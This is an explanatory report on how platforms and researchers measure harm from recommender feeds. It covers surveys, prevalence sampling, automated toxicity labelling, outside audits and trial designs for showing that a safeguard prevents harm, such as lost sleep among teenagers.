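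Small changes in wording can change survey results. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale when asking whether something was "worth your time", because that is a low bar. YouTube responded by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that ran up to "absolutely outstanding". A high share of favourable answers may therefore reflect the design of the scale more than users' opinions of the videos.

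### From a few answers to every video

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). To cover the remaining views, companies train a model on the answers they collect, use it to predict the missing ones, and add its predictions to the ranking score.

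*USM* (Yu, Wen et al., 2024) describes how TikTok uses this method for harm as well as satisfaction. One of its surveys asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. People who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as sexually suggestive, hateful or violent content. A model estimates how likely each viewer is to give each answer about each video, and the ranking formula includes these estimates as weighted terms alongside predicted likes and follows.

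After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate at which surveyed users called videos inappropriate by 2.06%. The survey figure is a relative decline, so if the rate had been 5% before the launch, it would have fallen to about 4.9%.

Facebook surveys viewers of Reels, its short-video service, about how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by its old behavioural rules. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Many of the model's inputs are predictions of behaviour that the ranking system was already making, so the behavioural data contained more information about people's interests than the old rules extracted. This supports the defenders of behavioural data, although Meta needed the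 surveys to learn how to interpret it.

In a test with more than 10 million users, the new model raised total engagement by 5.2% and cut low survey ratings by 6.84%, but it reduced violations of the platform's rules by only 0.34%. Users can therefore become more satisfied with their feeds while the amount of rule-breaking content hardly changes.

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explain about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). If both follow a bell curve, the model will correctly pick which of two random posts a user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict, since the same person might answer differently on another day.

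Weak predictions can still be useful across millions of posts. If the correlation between predicted and actual ratings is 0.2, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would have actual ratings about 0.35 standard deviations above average. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

But a company can't use these predictions to show that it has prevented harm. A model that relies mainly on behaviour will miss distress that doesn't affect behaviour, and the predicted score can rise just because the ranking system selects for it. The company has to survey users again, in both the treatment and control groups. TikTok's figure for inappropriate videos is useful because it comes from people's answers.

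### Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a method that needs no survey. It uses a rare action with a fairly clear meaning, called an anchor, to estimate what more common actions mean. On Twitter, the anchor was "See less often", which users could tap on a notification about a tweet.

The method treats value as a hidden fact, V, which is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if not. It assumes that nobody taps "See less often" on a tweet they value. In the simplest version:

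P(V = 0 given an action) = P(tap given that action) ÷ P(tap given V = 0)

Suppose users value half of all tweets, tap on 1% of them, and tap only on tweets they don't value. They then tap on 2% of the tweets they don't value. If they tap on only 0.1% of the tweets they retweet, then 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%, of retweets are of tweets they don't value. There would therefore be a 95% probability that a user values a tweet they retweet.

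This version breaks down because people often open a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. If 3% of those who open one then tap "See less often", the formula implies that 150% of opened tweets have no value. On Twitter's data, it gave impossible results of this kind for almost every action. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which others, and let opening or clicking on a notification change the chance of a tap. The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

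- Whatever else the user has done, the chance of a tap depends on whether they value the tweet.
- The tap doesn't affect the other recorded actions, since it usually comes last.
- Once somebody has tapped, how they reached the tweet gives no further information about whether they valued it.

Using three days of data on millions of users, the model estimated the probability that a user valued the tweet at 65% after a click, 84% after following a link in it, 93% after a reply and 95% after spending more than 12 seconds on it. In the model, a long spell in the app was much better evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there than if they were already using Twitter.

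The exact percentages depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. To estimate how value affects opening and clicking, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They warn that this part of the method gives only a rough estimate. They checked that the order of the actions looked sensible but didn't compare the results with survey answers, though they recommend this as a further test.

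The 93% for replies looks too high, given that Epstein and colleagues later found that replies on X were almost unrelated to users' values. But the two studies measured different things, since a person can value a tweet that conflicts with their values for the chance to argue with it. The anchor, "See less often", may also be less trustworthy than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that some Twitter users dismissed or reported posts to benefit their own account or a cause. And people who want content that harms them won't tap "See less often".

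Later work at Meta supports learning from rare signals in general, though not this particular model. Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same, so the request can correct a misleading like. In 2022, Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding the predictions to its ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. The newer Reels model also uses a rare signal to interpret common behaviour, but the signal comes from survey answers, so Meta doesn't have to assume what tapping a button means.

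### An outside index of people's experiences

Companies decide which of their own surveys to publish, so independent surveys are a useful check. Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, began with a nationally representative sample of 1,965 American adults. Researchers question the panel repeatedly about each service they use. They ask whether, in the past 28 days, people have:

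- experienced something there that affected them negatively
- seen content they considered bad for the world
- felt a meaningful connection with others
- learned something useful or important

The survey had run for six rounds by January 2025. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that in the sixth, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's reported seeing content they considered bad for the world, the two highest rates among 16 services. X also had the highest rate of negative personal experiences. YouTube had the highest share of users who reported learning something useful, at 50.9%, in a statistical tie with Reddit. Most users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging reported a meaningful connection.

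The trends are less certain than the rankings. Motyl reported in *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* (2024) that negative personal experiences had fallen after one year by 37% on Nextdoor, 36% on Reddit, 34% on TikTok and 21% on Facebook, all statistically significant changes. By January 2025, only Nextdoor's fall since the first round was clearly significant. Small samples are part of the reason for this uncertainty. About 15.5% of American adults use Reddit, or roughly 300 people in a panel of this size, so the margin of error on a rate of 25% is about five percentage points, and the index cannot measure much rarer harms.

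A negative experience also isn't necessarily harm, and the service isn't necessarily to blame. Nextdoor's users often reported learning about crimes near their homes, and a follow-up study found that they valued these discussions for helping them stay safe. Users of other services mentioned a school shooting and the war in Gaza. The index can show that people on X have more bad experiences than people on Pinterest, but not how much of the difference comes from ranking, since the two services attract different users and topics.

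Users who leave can distort the index, just as they distort average engagement. X lost more than a quarter of its American users over the two years. If people with bad experiences were more likely to leave, the rate of bad experiences among remaining users understates the problem. Because the index is based on repeated surveys of the same people, researchers can check for this by looking at what the people who left had reported earlier.

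### Why reports of experiences change more easily than well-being

Users' answers to some survey questions about their experiences depend almost directly on ranking. If a platform ranks nudity lower, fewer people will say they have seen any. General well-being also depends on work, health, family and much else, so even a helpful change to a feed may barely affect it. Cunningham and colleagues report that large ranking changes typically shifted such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks.

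Suppose a change cuts the share of users who suffer harassment in a month from 10% to 8%, and harassment lowers a victim's well-being by 0.3 standard deviations (SD). Average well-being then rises by 2% of 0.3, or 0.006 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a company would need about 3,200 responses per group if it asked about harassment and about 436,000 per group if it used a well-being scale.

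In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to reward "meaningful social interactions". A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. An internal Instagram study of Project Daisy, which hid likes, found that it reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. That weakens the finding, reported in the Shorenstein Center's discussion paper, that Project Daisy improved teenagers' well-being, though an average over all users could hide a benefit to teenagers.

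Narrow questions are therefore better for testing a particular safeguard, but they can miss its harmful side effects. The trial that hid toxic posts would have looked like a success if participants had been asked only about seeing toxic posts, but their symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse.

### Who answers, and what they can report

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that only about 2% of users answered surveys in a large Google recommender system, and that satisfied users were more likely to answer. Suppose half of 10,000 viewers are satisfied, and 3% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey compared with 1% of the rest. The company would receive 150 favourable answers and 50 unfavourable ones, and would conclude that 75% of viewers are satisfied.

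The usual remedy is to weight each answer by one divided by the person's chance of answering. The 150 favourable answers then count 33.3 times each and the 50 unfavourable ones 100 times, which restores the correct 50%. In Google's live test, a model trained with such weights reduced unsatisfying recommendations, especially for people who seldom answered surveys. But a company must estimate each person's chance of answering from data such as their location, viewing history and past responses. If a distressed teenager and a contented one look alike in these data and only the contented one answers, weighting can't correct the result.

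Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because a product change can affect who responds. If a new feed makes unhappy users close the app before the survey appears, satisfaction will seem to rise. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) adapts methods for missing data to randomised experiments and tries them in a simulation. These methods still need information that explains why people didn't answer.

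The timing of a question affects who receives it and what they remember. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who recoil at once are never asked. In the survey described in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Meta's researchers avoided this by choosing videos at random, whether or not people had skipped them. They also limited errors of memory by asking immediately afterwards and showing the video beside the question. That isn't possible for questions about a whole month. Asking about a shorter period helps, but it captures fewer rare events. Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins, which leaves out anyone who doesn't come back.

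People who take the same survey repeatedly can also learn to answer "no". In the Neely index, reporting a bad experience leads to further questions, so some participants might answer "no" to finish sooner. Motyl thinks this is highly unlikely to explain the falls in reported bad experiences, because they were concentrated on a few services and people who reported a problem in one round tended to do so in others. The second reason is weaker than the first, since everyone could report less while the same people still reported the most. Giving everyone the same number of follow-up questions would remove the incentive.

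People can't report a harm they don't know about, however the question is worded. Someone who believes a false health claim may sincerely rate the video that made it as useful. A randomised experiment can measure knowledge or symptoms directly, as the toxicity trial did, so participants don't need to know what changed or why. It still requires enough people and a good guess about which harm to look for. Surveys of users can't measure harm to others, so researchers have to question the people affected.

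Children need separate surveys, because the Neely panel consists of adults. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked American teenagers about TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat and found that their experiences of messaging, screen time and cyberbullying differed by platform. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, draws on surveys of children and their parents in late 2025 and again in March and April 2026, about three months after the country restricted social media accounts for under-16s. Asking parents as well helps with younger children, but parents can report only what they know, and children who have kept an account despite the restrictions have a reason to hide it.

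### Answers that favour one's own side, and surveys that become targets

Accurate survey answers can also lead a ranking system to show harmful posts. In the simulated Twitter feed ranked by users' stated preferences, most attacks on the other side remained. One remedy is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users, added up for each account, identified low-quality content. This method may work badly for a small group that everyone else dislikes, since its members' posts could draw negative reactions even from users who usually disagree with each other.

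Companies also choose which questions to ask. According to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial decision. The company can then present a choice it had already made as its users' preference.

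Bakhshi and colleagues designed a question to predict whether people would return, asking users how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model of next-day return raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the "worth your time" question added nothing. When Meta used predicted answers in its ranking for 14 days, people visited slightly more often and reported less content. These are good results for the company and probably for many users, but the question measures expected retention, and someone who can't stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely".

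Some companies make this problem worse by validating their surveys against engagement. As evidence that Kuaishou's questionnaire works, Li and colleagues report that satisfied users also engage more with the video. Yu and colleagues similarly report a strong correlation between favourable answers and the number of daily users. Such checks can show that people aren't answering at random. But companies survey users because engagement can mislead, and a company that keeps only the questions whose answers agree with engagement will discard those most likely to reveal a conflict.

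A partial remedy is to use some questions only for evaluation, not ranking, preferably with an outside body choosing the wording and the sample. But even an outside index can influence what companies do. Nextdoor, which had the clearest fall in bad experiences, has used the Neely findings to improve its service. The fall could reflect a real improvement or a narrow effort to reduce what the index measures. Telling which would require evidence about harms the questions don't cover.

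## Can exposure to harmful content be counted directly?

Survey results depend on who answers and what they remember. A company can avoid both problems by examining what it showed people, but somebody then has to decide which items were harmful.

### How platforms calculate prevalence

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, which is an estimate of the share of all views, excluding spam, that went to rule-breaking videos. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company takes a sample of views, sends the videos to reviewers and bases the estimate on their decisions. YouTube (2021) first published the rate as 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. Meta also samples and labels content, and publishes a separate prevalence figure for each type of violation.

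Sampling views has a clear advantage over counting complaints or removals, because the sample includes violations that nobody noticed at the time.

Even a low rate can mean many views of rule-breaking content. On a service with 10 billion views a day, 0.05% is 5 million. The average also doesn't show how those views are spread across users. Suppose a million people each see 1,000 posts a week. At the same rate, 500,000 of their views go to rule-breaking posts. If exposure were equal, each person would see one such post every two weeks. But if 1% of people account for 80% of the exposure, as happened with links to dubious websites on Twitter in 2016, those 10,000 people see 40 such posts a week each, and everyone else sees about one every ten weeks. If the company then stopped showing rule-breaking posts to the other 99%, its published rate would fall by a fifth, to 0.04%, but the worst-affected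 users would still see 40 a week.

Published rates also change for reasons unrelated to what people see. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explain several recent changes.

| Type of content | Earlier prevalence | Later prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
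| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% (late 2025) | Better training and procedures for reviewers |

If Meta's explanation is right, the Instagram nudity figure rose by roughly half because reviewers labelled the samples differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook. Rule changes also affect the measured rate. YouTube's rate rose slightly after it tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A company that relaxed a rule could lower its rate while showing people the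 same videos.

Labelling errors have such a large effect because violations are rare. If 5 of every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the rules, and reviewers miss 1 of those 5 but wrongly flag 1 in every 1,000 harmless views, they will count about 14 violations, of which about 10 will be mistakes.

Reviewing enough views to measure a low rate is also expensive. In a sample of 100,000 views with a true rate of 0.05%, reviewers would expect to find 50 violations but could easily find between 36 and 64 by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that cut the rate by a fifth, a company would need to label about 700,000 views with the safeguard and another 700,000 without it.

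### Can software do the labelling?

Software makes samples of that size affordable. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The company also uses language models to find and remove rule-breaking posts. If the models that count violations miss the same kinds of posts as the models that remove them, the published rate will be too low.

Researchers have mostly relied on Perspective, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. People usually read the score as the predicted share of raters who would call the comment toxic, so that 0.8 means eight in ten. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues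 that the scores don't correspond to agreement among raters, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring tool. One abusive word they describe scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult scored 0.97 in English. Perspective also flagged African-American English too often. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, and when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A platform using such a tool could therefore appear to halve its toxicity even if its posts stayed the same. Hartmann and colleagues also question the assumption that toxicity drives people away, since hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

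Tests on the datasets researchers usually use can make classifiers look much better than they are. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022. On average, only 0.7% were hateful. The researchers measured the detectors available in 2024 by average precision, which is 100% if a detector ranks every hateful tweet above all the others. Average precision was 40% on the usual datasets but 9.4% on the random tweets. One reason was that the detectors confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones, which were far more common.

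According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Researchers will probably replace it with large language models, which make different mistakes. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared several models with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The raters called 7.6% of comments toxic, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a smaller sample, flagged 27%. The word "you" caused many of the false alarms.

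| Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | No "you" or similar word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often. Haiku's labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the problem worse.

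This bias could mislead a company that tests a new ranking. If the new feed showed more conversations, toxicity scores from a model like Haiku would probably rise even if people judged the posts no more toxic than before.

Researchers often check a model with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human raters and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Yue and Vance prove that a model with a very high kappa of 0.9 could still produce estimates anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

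A model can also estimate the share of harmful content correctly while misclassifying many individual posts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested a model called Zephyr on tweets of which 43.0% were hateful, and the model estimated the share at 43.0%. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but the two errors cancelled out. If a safeguard then halved the true share to 21.5% and the error rates stayed the same, the errors would no longer cancel out. The model would estimate 33.5%, making the safeguard appear less than half as effective as it was.

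Human checks can correct much of this. Suppose a model flags 22% of all comments, and people label a random sample and flag 14.4 percentage points fewer comments in it than the model does. Subtracting the difference gives a corrected estimate of 7.6%. A company comparing two feeds would have to make the correction separately for each, since the model's errors may differ between them. Yue and Vance propose a more efficient version that uses the model's scores to help choose which comments people label. In simulated audits, a thousand human labels were enough to reject the false rise in Haiku's labels.

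Targeted checks can also work well. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a second system flagged conversations where a language model had probably made a mistake, for people to review. Reviewers found only 11 errors in 5,000 conversations that the system had not flagged.

Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers depends on being able to tell which labels are doubtful. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech detectors on TikTok data, using labels from either people or language models. With human labels, the detectors were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes. With language-model labels, the figure was 11–30% or 21–39%, depending on the model. A company that reviewed only uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the errors made by detectors trained on language-model labels.

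### What users report, and how long they watch

Users can label content themselves by reporting it. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of viewing on Kuaishou in 2022. They counted a video as unwanted if the viewer tapped "Do not recommend" or "Report". About 29% of users did so at least once. The analysis covers 7,601 of these users and 56 million viewings.

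Even among the 29% of Kuaishou's users who reported any videos, over 95% reported less than 1% of what they watched, and 60% reported less than one in a thousand. The other 71% reported nothing, so the absence of a report is very weak evidence that a video was welcome.

Watch time did little to distinguish videos that people reported from those they did not. The share of a video that people watched had much the same distribution for both, with one peak near zero and another near the full length. The clearest examples are videos that the same person saw twice.

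| What the viewer did | Share of repeat viewings | Average first viewing | Average second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reported the video | 99.79% | 2.71 seconds | 10.48 seconds |
| Reported it only the second time | 0.11% | 0.50 seconds | 10.73 seconds |
| Reported it both times | 0.07% | 7.74 seconds | 7.85 seconds |

People who reported a video only on the second viewing had barely watched it the first time, but watched for more than ten seconds the second time. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may examine unwanted content more carefully before reporting it. But second viewings were also much longer for videos that nobody reported, so the increase isn't specific to unwanted videos. Ten seconds of viewing was as typical of videos people were about to report as of videos they left alone.

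Very short viewings were more informative, and the researchers think these viewings could serve as an early warning. But they would produce many false alarms, because 21% of all viewings had no watch time.

### Setting a limit on unwanted videos

De Toni and colleagues use these scarce reports to limit how much unwanted content a recommender shows. Their method, conformal risk control, works with any existing ranking system:

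1. The system gives each video a score for each user, such as how relevant the video is likely to be or how unlikely the user is to report it.
2. The company sets aside records from n users that it did not use to train the system. These records show which videos each person reported.
3. For each possible threshold, the company removes the videos that score below it. It then calculates R, the average share of the remaining recommendations that these users reported.
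4. It chooses the lowest threshold at which nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) is no higher than a chosen limit, α.
5. It applies that threshold to future recommendations.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the company has records from 999 users. If a threshold of 0.4 leaves R at 1.2%, the formula gives 1.3%, which is too high. If a threshold of 0.5 brings R down to 0.8%, the formula gives 0.9%, so the company can use it. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next user will report everything. With records from only 99 users, that term alone would equal 1%, so the company would have to remove every video that any of those users had reported.

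The method then guarantees that the expected share of unwanted videos will be no higher than α. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new ones come from the same mix and could have arrived in any order. A change in users' tastes, a sudden news event or a change in the recommender itself could break this assumption. The guarantee also requires that the share of unwanted videos never rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

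Removing videos can leave a user with too few, so the researchers filled the gaps with videos the person had already seen and not reported. The guarantee holds only if people never report these videos on a second viewing, but the table of repeat viewings shows that they sometimes do. The share of unwanted content exceeded the limit when the researchers allowed any unreported video to be reused, but stayed within it when they reused only videos the person had watched for some time. Watch time was therefore useful for choosing replacements, even though it couldn't identify unwanted videos in general.

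In tests with 5,657 users and lists of 20 recommendations, removing videos and replacing them both reduced unwanted content by the chosen amounts. Replacement harmed ranking quality less, but both methods lost some videos that people would have wanted. The system had to remove or replace every recommendation to eliminate unwanted content entirely.

The guarantee applies to the average user, so a 1% limit would hold even if one person in a hundred received nothing but unwanted videos and everyone else received none. People who report a lot also strongly influence the threshold, so the system removes more than necessary for people who report little. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user with enough data.

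The more serious problem for harm prevention is that the method can limit only what people report, so it treats harmful videos as safe when people want to watch them.

### Audits from outside

Outside researchers can't sample a platform's views, but they can create test accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up three accounts for each combination of country (France, Italy or Sweden) and stated age (13, 16, 19 or 40). The accounts scrolled through the "For You" feed, and in a later phase they also searched for terms related to harmful content. They collected 36,971 videos, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sample of about a tenth of these for about $50, using eight frames, the caption and a transcript from each video.

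When the accounts only scrolled, the share of videos that the model labelled harmful ranged from 22.5% for French 19-year-olds to 48.6% for Italian 19-year-olds. In the later phase, 35–56% of search results were harmful, and the share of harmful videos in the feeds then returned roughly to its earlier levels.

These rates aren't comparable with Meta's prevalence figures, which are hundreds of times lower. The audit's definition of harmful content includes sexually suggestive videos, some of which TikTok allows for adults, and these made up 23.8 of the 39.0 percentage points in Italy's overall scrolling rate. The model also agreed only moderately with human labels, with a kappa of 0.42 on 300 videos. When the researchers corrected for its errors, the estimate for French 40-year-olds rose above Italy's, to about 49%. Unlike real people, the accounts paused for no more than a second between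 scrolls. Saffari and Pierri describe the results as upper bounds on what TikTok can show, not as estimates of what its users see.

European law lets users request the data that a company holds about them, which they can then donate to researchers. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, classed 27% of them as highly likely to be addicted, and invited all of them to donate their data. Although 430 signed up, dropouts left 227, or 14% of those surveyed. The study concerned addiction rather than harmful content, but the same design could connect what people watched with how they were doing.

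Few people agree to donate their data, and those who do may not be typical users. The study also obtained details for only 88% of the videos, because the rest had been deleted or belonged to accounts that had since become private. If TikTok removed some of the missing videos for breaking its rules, an audit would undercount harmful content.

### From exposure to harm

Counting exposure assumes that an item is harmful in itself, but people often disagree about which items are harmful. Participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated, and their answers depended partly on their own experience of harassment. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, even if the comment was most likely to hurt the people in the minority.

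*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) surveyed Chinese teenagers aged 12 to 17 about short-video services. Most had seen potentially harmful videos, but most reported little discomfort. The researchers suggest that teenagers have come to regard such videos as normal. Alternatively, the videos may have done most of them no harm. An exposure count can't distinguish between these explanations, and asking teenagers about discomfort may not either, since a video could change their behaviour without upsetting them.

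The same video can even help one person and hurt another. A frank account of recovering from self-harm might give one viewer hope and bring back another's urge to self-harm. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 test accounts on TikTok for a week and found supportive and potentially harmful mental-health videos in the same feeds. When accounts watched such videos for longer, the topic grew to about 45% of their recommendations. For accounts that skipped them, the figure was 11–13%, but about the same proportion of those videos was harmful. Showing less of the topic would therefore have reduced exposure to supportive videos as well as harmful ones.

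Removing content can also cause harm. Meta reports that its enforcement is about 91% accurate on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that 8–9% of its actions are mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers labelled replies arguing against hate as hateful, and flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Removing such posts would lower measured toxicity by silencing some of the people moderation is supposed to protect. Even accurate removal may harm readers. In the trial where hiding toxic posts seemed to worsen symptoms of anxiety and depression, almost no toxic posts got through, so a company tracking only prevalence would have counted the filter as a success.

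## How could a platform show that it has prevented harm?

A feed can improve by one measure and still leave its users worse off, as the toxicity filter case suggested, so the claim "our feed is safer" is too vague to test. A company has to specify which harm it claims to have prevented, such as lost sleep or unwanted sexual messages, and for which users, because a change can help most users but hurt those who were already struggling.

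To show that it has prevented a harm, a platform has to measure that harm separately from engagement, comparing a randomly chosen group of users who have the safeguard with another group who don't. The test must last long enough for early results to reverse, as they did at YouTube and Facebook. The platform also has to report results for the worst-affected users separately, because their losses barely change the average. Somebody outside the company should approve the plan beforehand and see the data afterwards, because a company that chooses the question and the end date after looking at the results can nearly always find something that improved.

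This is the standard for claiming that a safeguard worked. A platform may need much less evidence to introduce one, especially if the safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is severe.

### An example: teenagers' sleep

Suppose a short-video service introduces a night break for users aged 13 to 17. Autoplay stops at 11 p.m. on school nights, and 15 minutes later the feed shows no more videos unless the user asks for them. The company wants to claim that the break prevents lost sleep. The numbers in this example are invented.

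The company's records show that average viewing after 11 p.m. fell from 40 minutes to 28. The teenagers may have spent those 12 minutes asleep, on the same app under a parent's account, or on other apps, as people who left Instagram did. A team with a watch-time target would record the same 12 minutes as a loss. Watch time alone can't settle whether anyone slept more, which was also the gap in the sleep-reminder experiment. The company could fill it with a trial like this:

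| Part of the claim | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Lost sleep on school nights |
| Population | Users aged 13–17, including any who quit during the trial |
| Main outcome | Minutes of sleep, from a short diary each morning; 1,000 participants also wear a sleep tracker as a check |
| Comparison | Random assignment to the night break or the existing feed, with 15,000 teenagers in each group |
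| Length | One school term |
| Worst affected | The tenth who watched most after 11 p.m. before the trial |
| Harm limits | The share sleeping under six hours must not rise by more than 1 percentage point, nor symptoms of anxiety and depression by more than 0.1 SD |
| Outside check | A university team registers the plan, holds the diaries and publishes the result |

The company may claim success only if the whole 95% range for the change in sleep is above zero and the ranges for both harm measures stay within their limits.

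If sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, about 2,300 teenagers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-minute change in the average. Checking the limit on very short sleep requires far more people. If 10% of teenagers sleep under six hours and the break has no effect on that share, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 14,000 per group. Teenagers also keep each other awake, so the company might prefer to assign whole schools rather than individuals. With 20 participants per school and a modest correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates' sleep, it would need about twice as many people.

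Suppose the company assigns individuals to have the break or not, and those with the break sleep 6 minutes longer a night on average, with a 95% range of 4.6 to 7.4 minutes. The share sleeping under six hours falls from 10.0% to 9.2%, and symptoms hardly change. The company can now say that the break added about six minutes of sleep a night, half as much as it would have inferred from the fall in viewing.

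Among the heaviest night-time viewers, however, the gain is only 2 minutes, with a range from a loss of 2.3 minutes to a gain of 6.3. So the company can't say the break helped them, although they probably needed it most.

### Why "no significant change" is not evidence of safety

Companies also want to show that ordinary product changes do no harm. Suppose the same service tests a new ranking model and announces that teenagers' sleep "did not change significantly". This means only that the trial couldn't distinguish the change from zero, and a small trial could miss even a large loss of sleep.

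A non-inferiority test puts the burden the other way round. The company first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and the new model passes only if the trial rules out anything worse:

estimated loss + 1.96 × standard error < margin

With a margin of five minutes of sleep, four possible trials would give these results:

| Teenagers per group | Estimated loss | 95% range | Significant change? | Loss of 5 minutes ruled out? |
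|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 minutes | −7.8 to 15.8 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 1 minute | −1.4 to 3.4 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 4 minutes | 1.6 to 6.4 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 2 minutes | 0.8 to 3.2 | Yes | Yes |

In the first trial, the company could truthfully report no significant change even though teenagers might be losing a quarter of an hour of sleep each night. In the last, the loss is almost certainly real but smaller than the company had agreed to accept. A company therefore does better by running small, noisy trials if it only has to show "no significant harm", but has a reason to run large ones if it has to show non-inferiority.

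The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and it can't be derived statistically. An average loss of five minutes of sleep could mean that every teenager loses five minutes or that one in twenty loses 100, so the trial of the night break also sets a limit on the share of teenagers who sleep very little.

### Comparison groups at risk

TikTok already had something like the right comparison group. Reddick reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (2026) that the company excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that the group consisted of 15 million people in the United States and that its purpose was to measure engagement.

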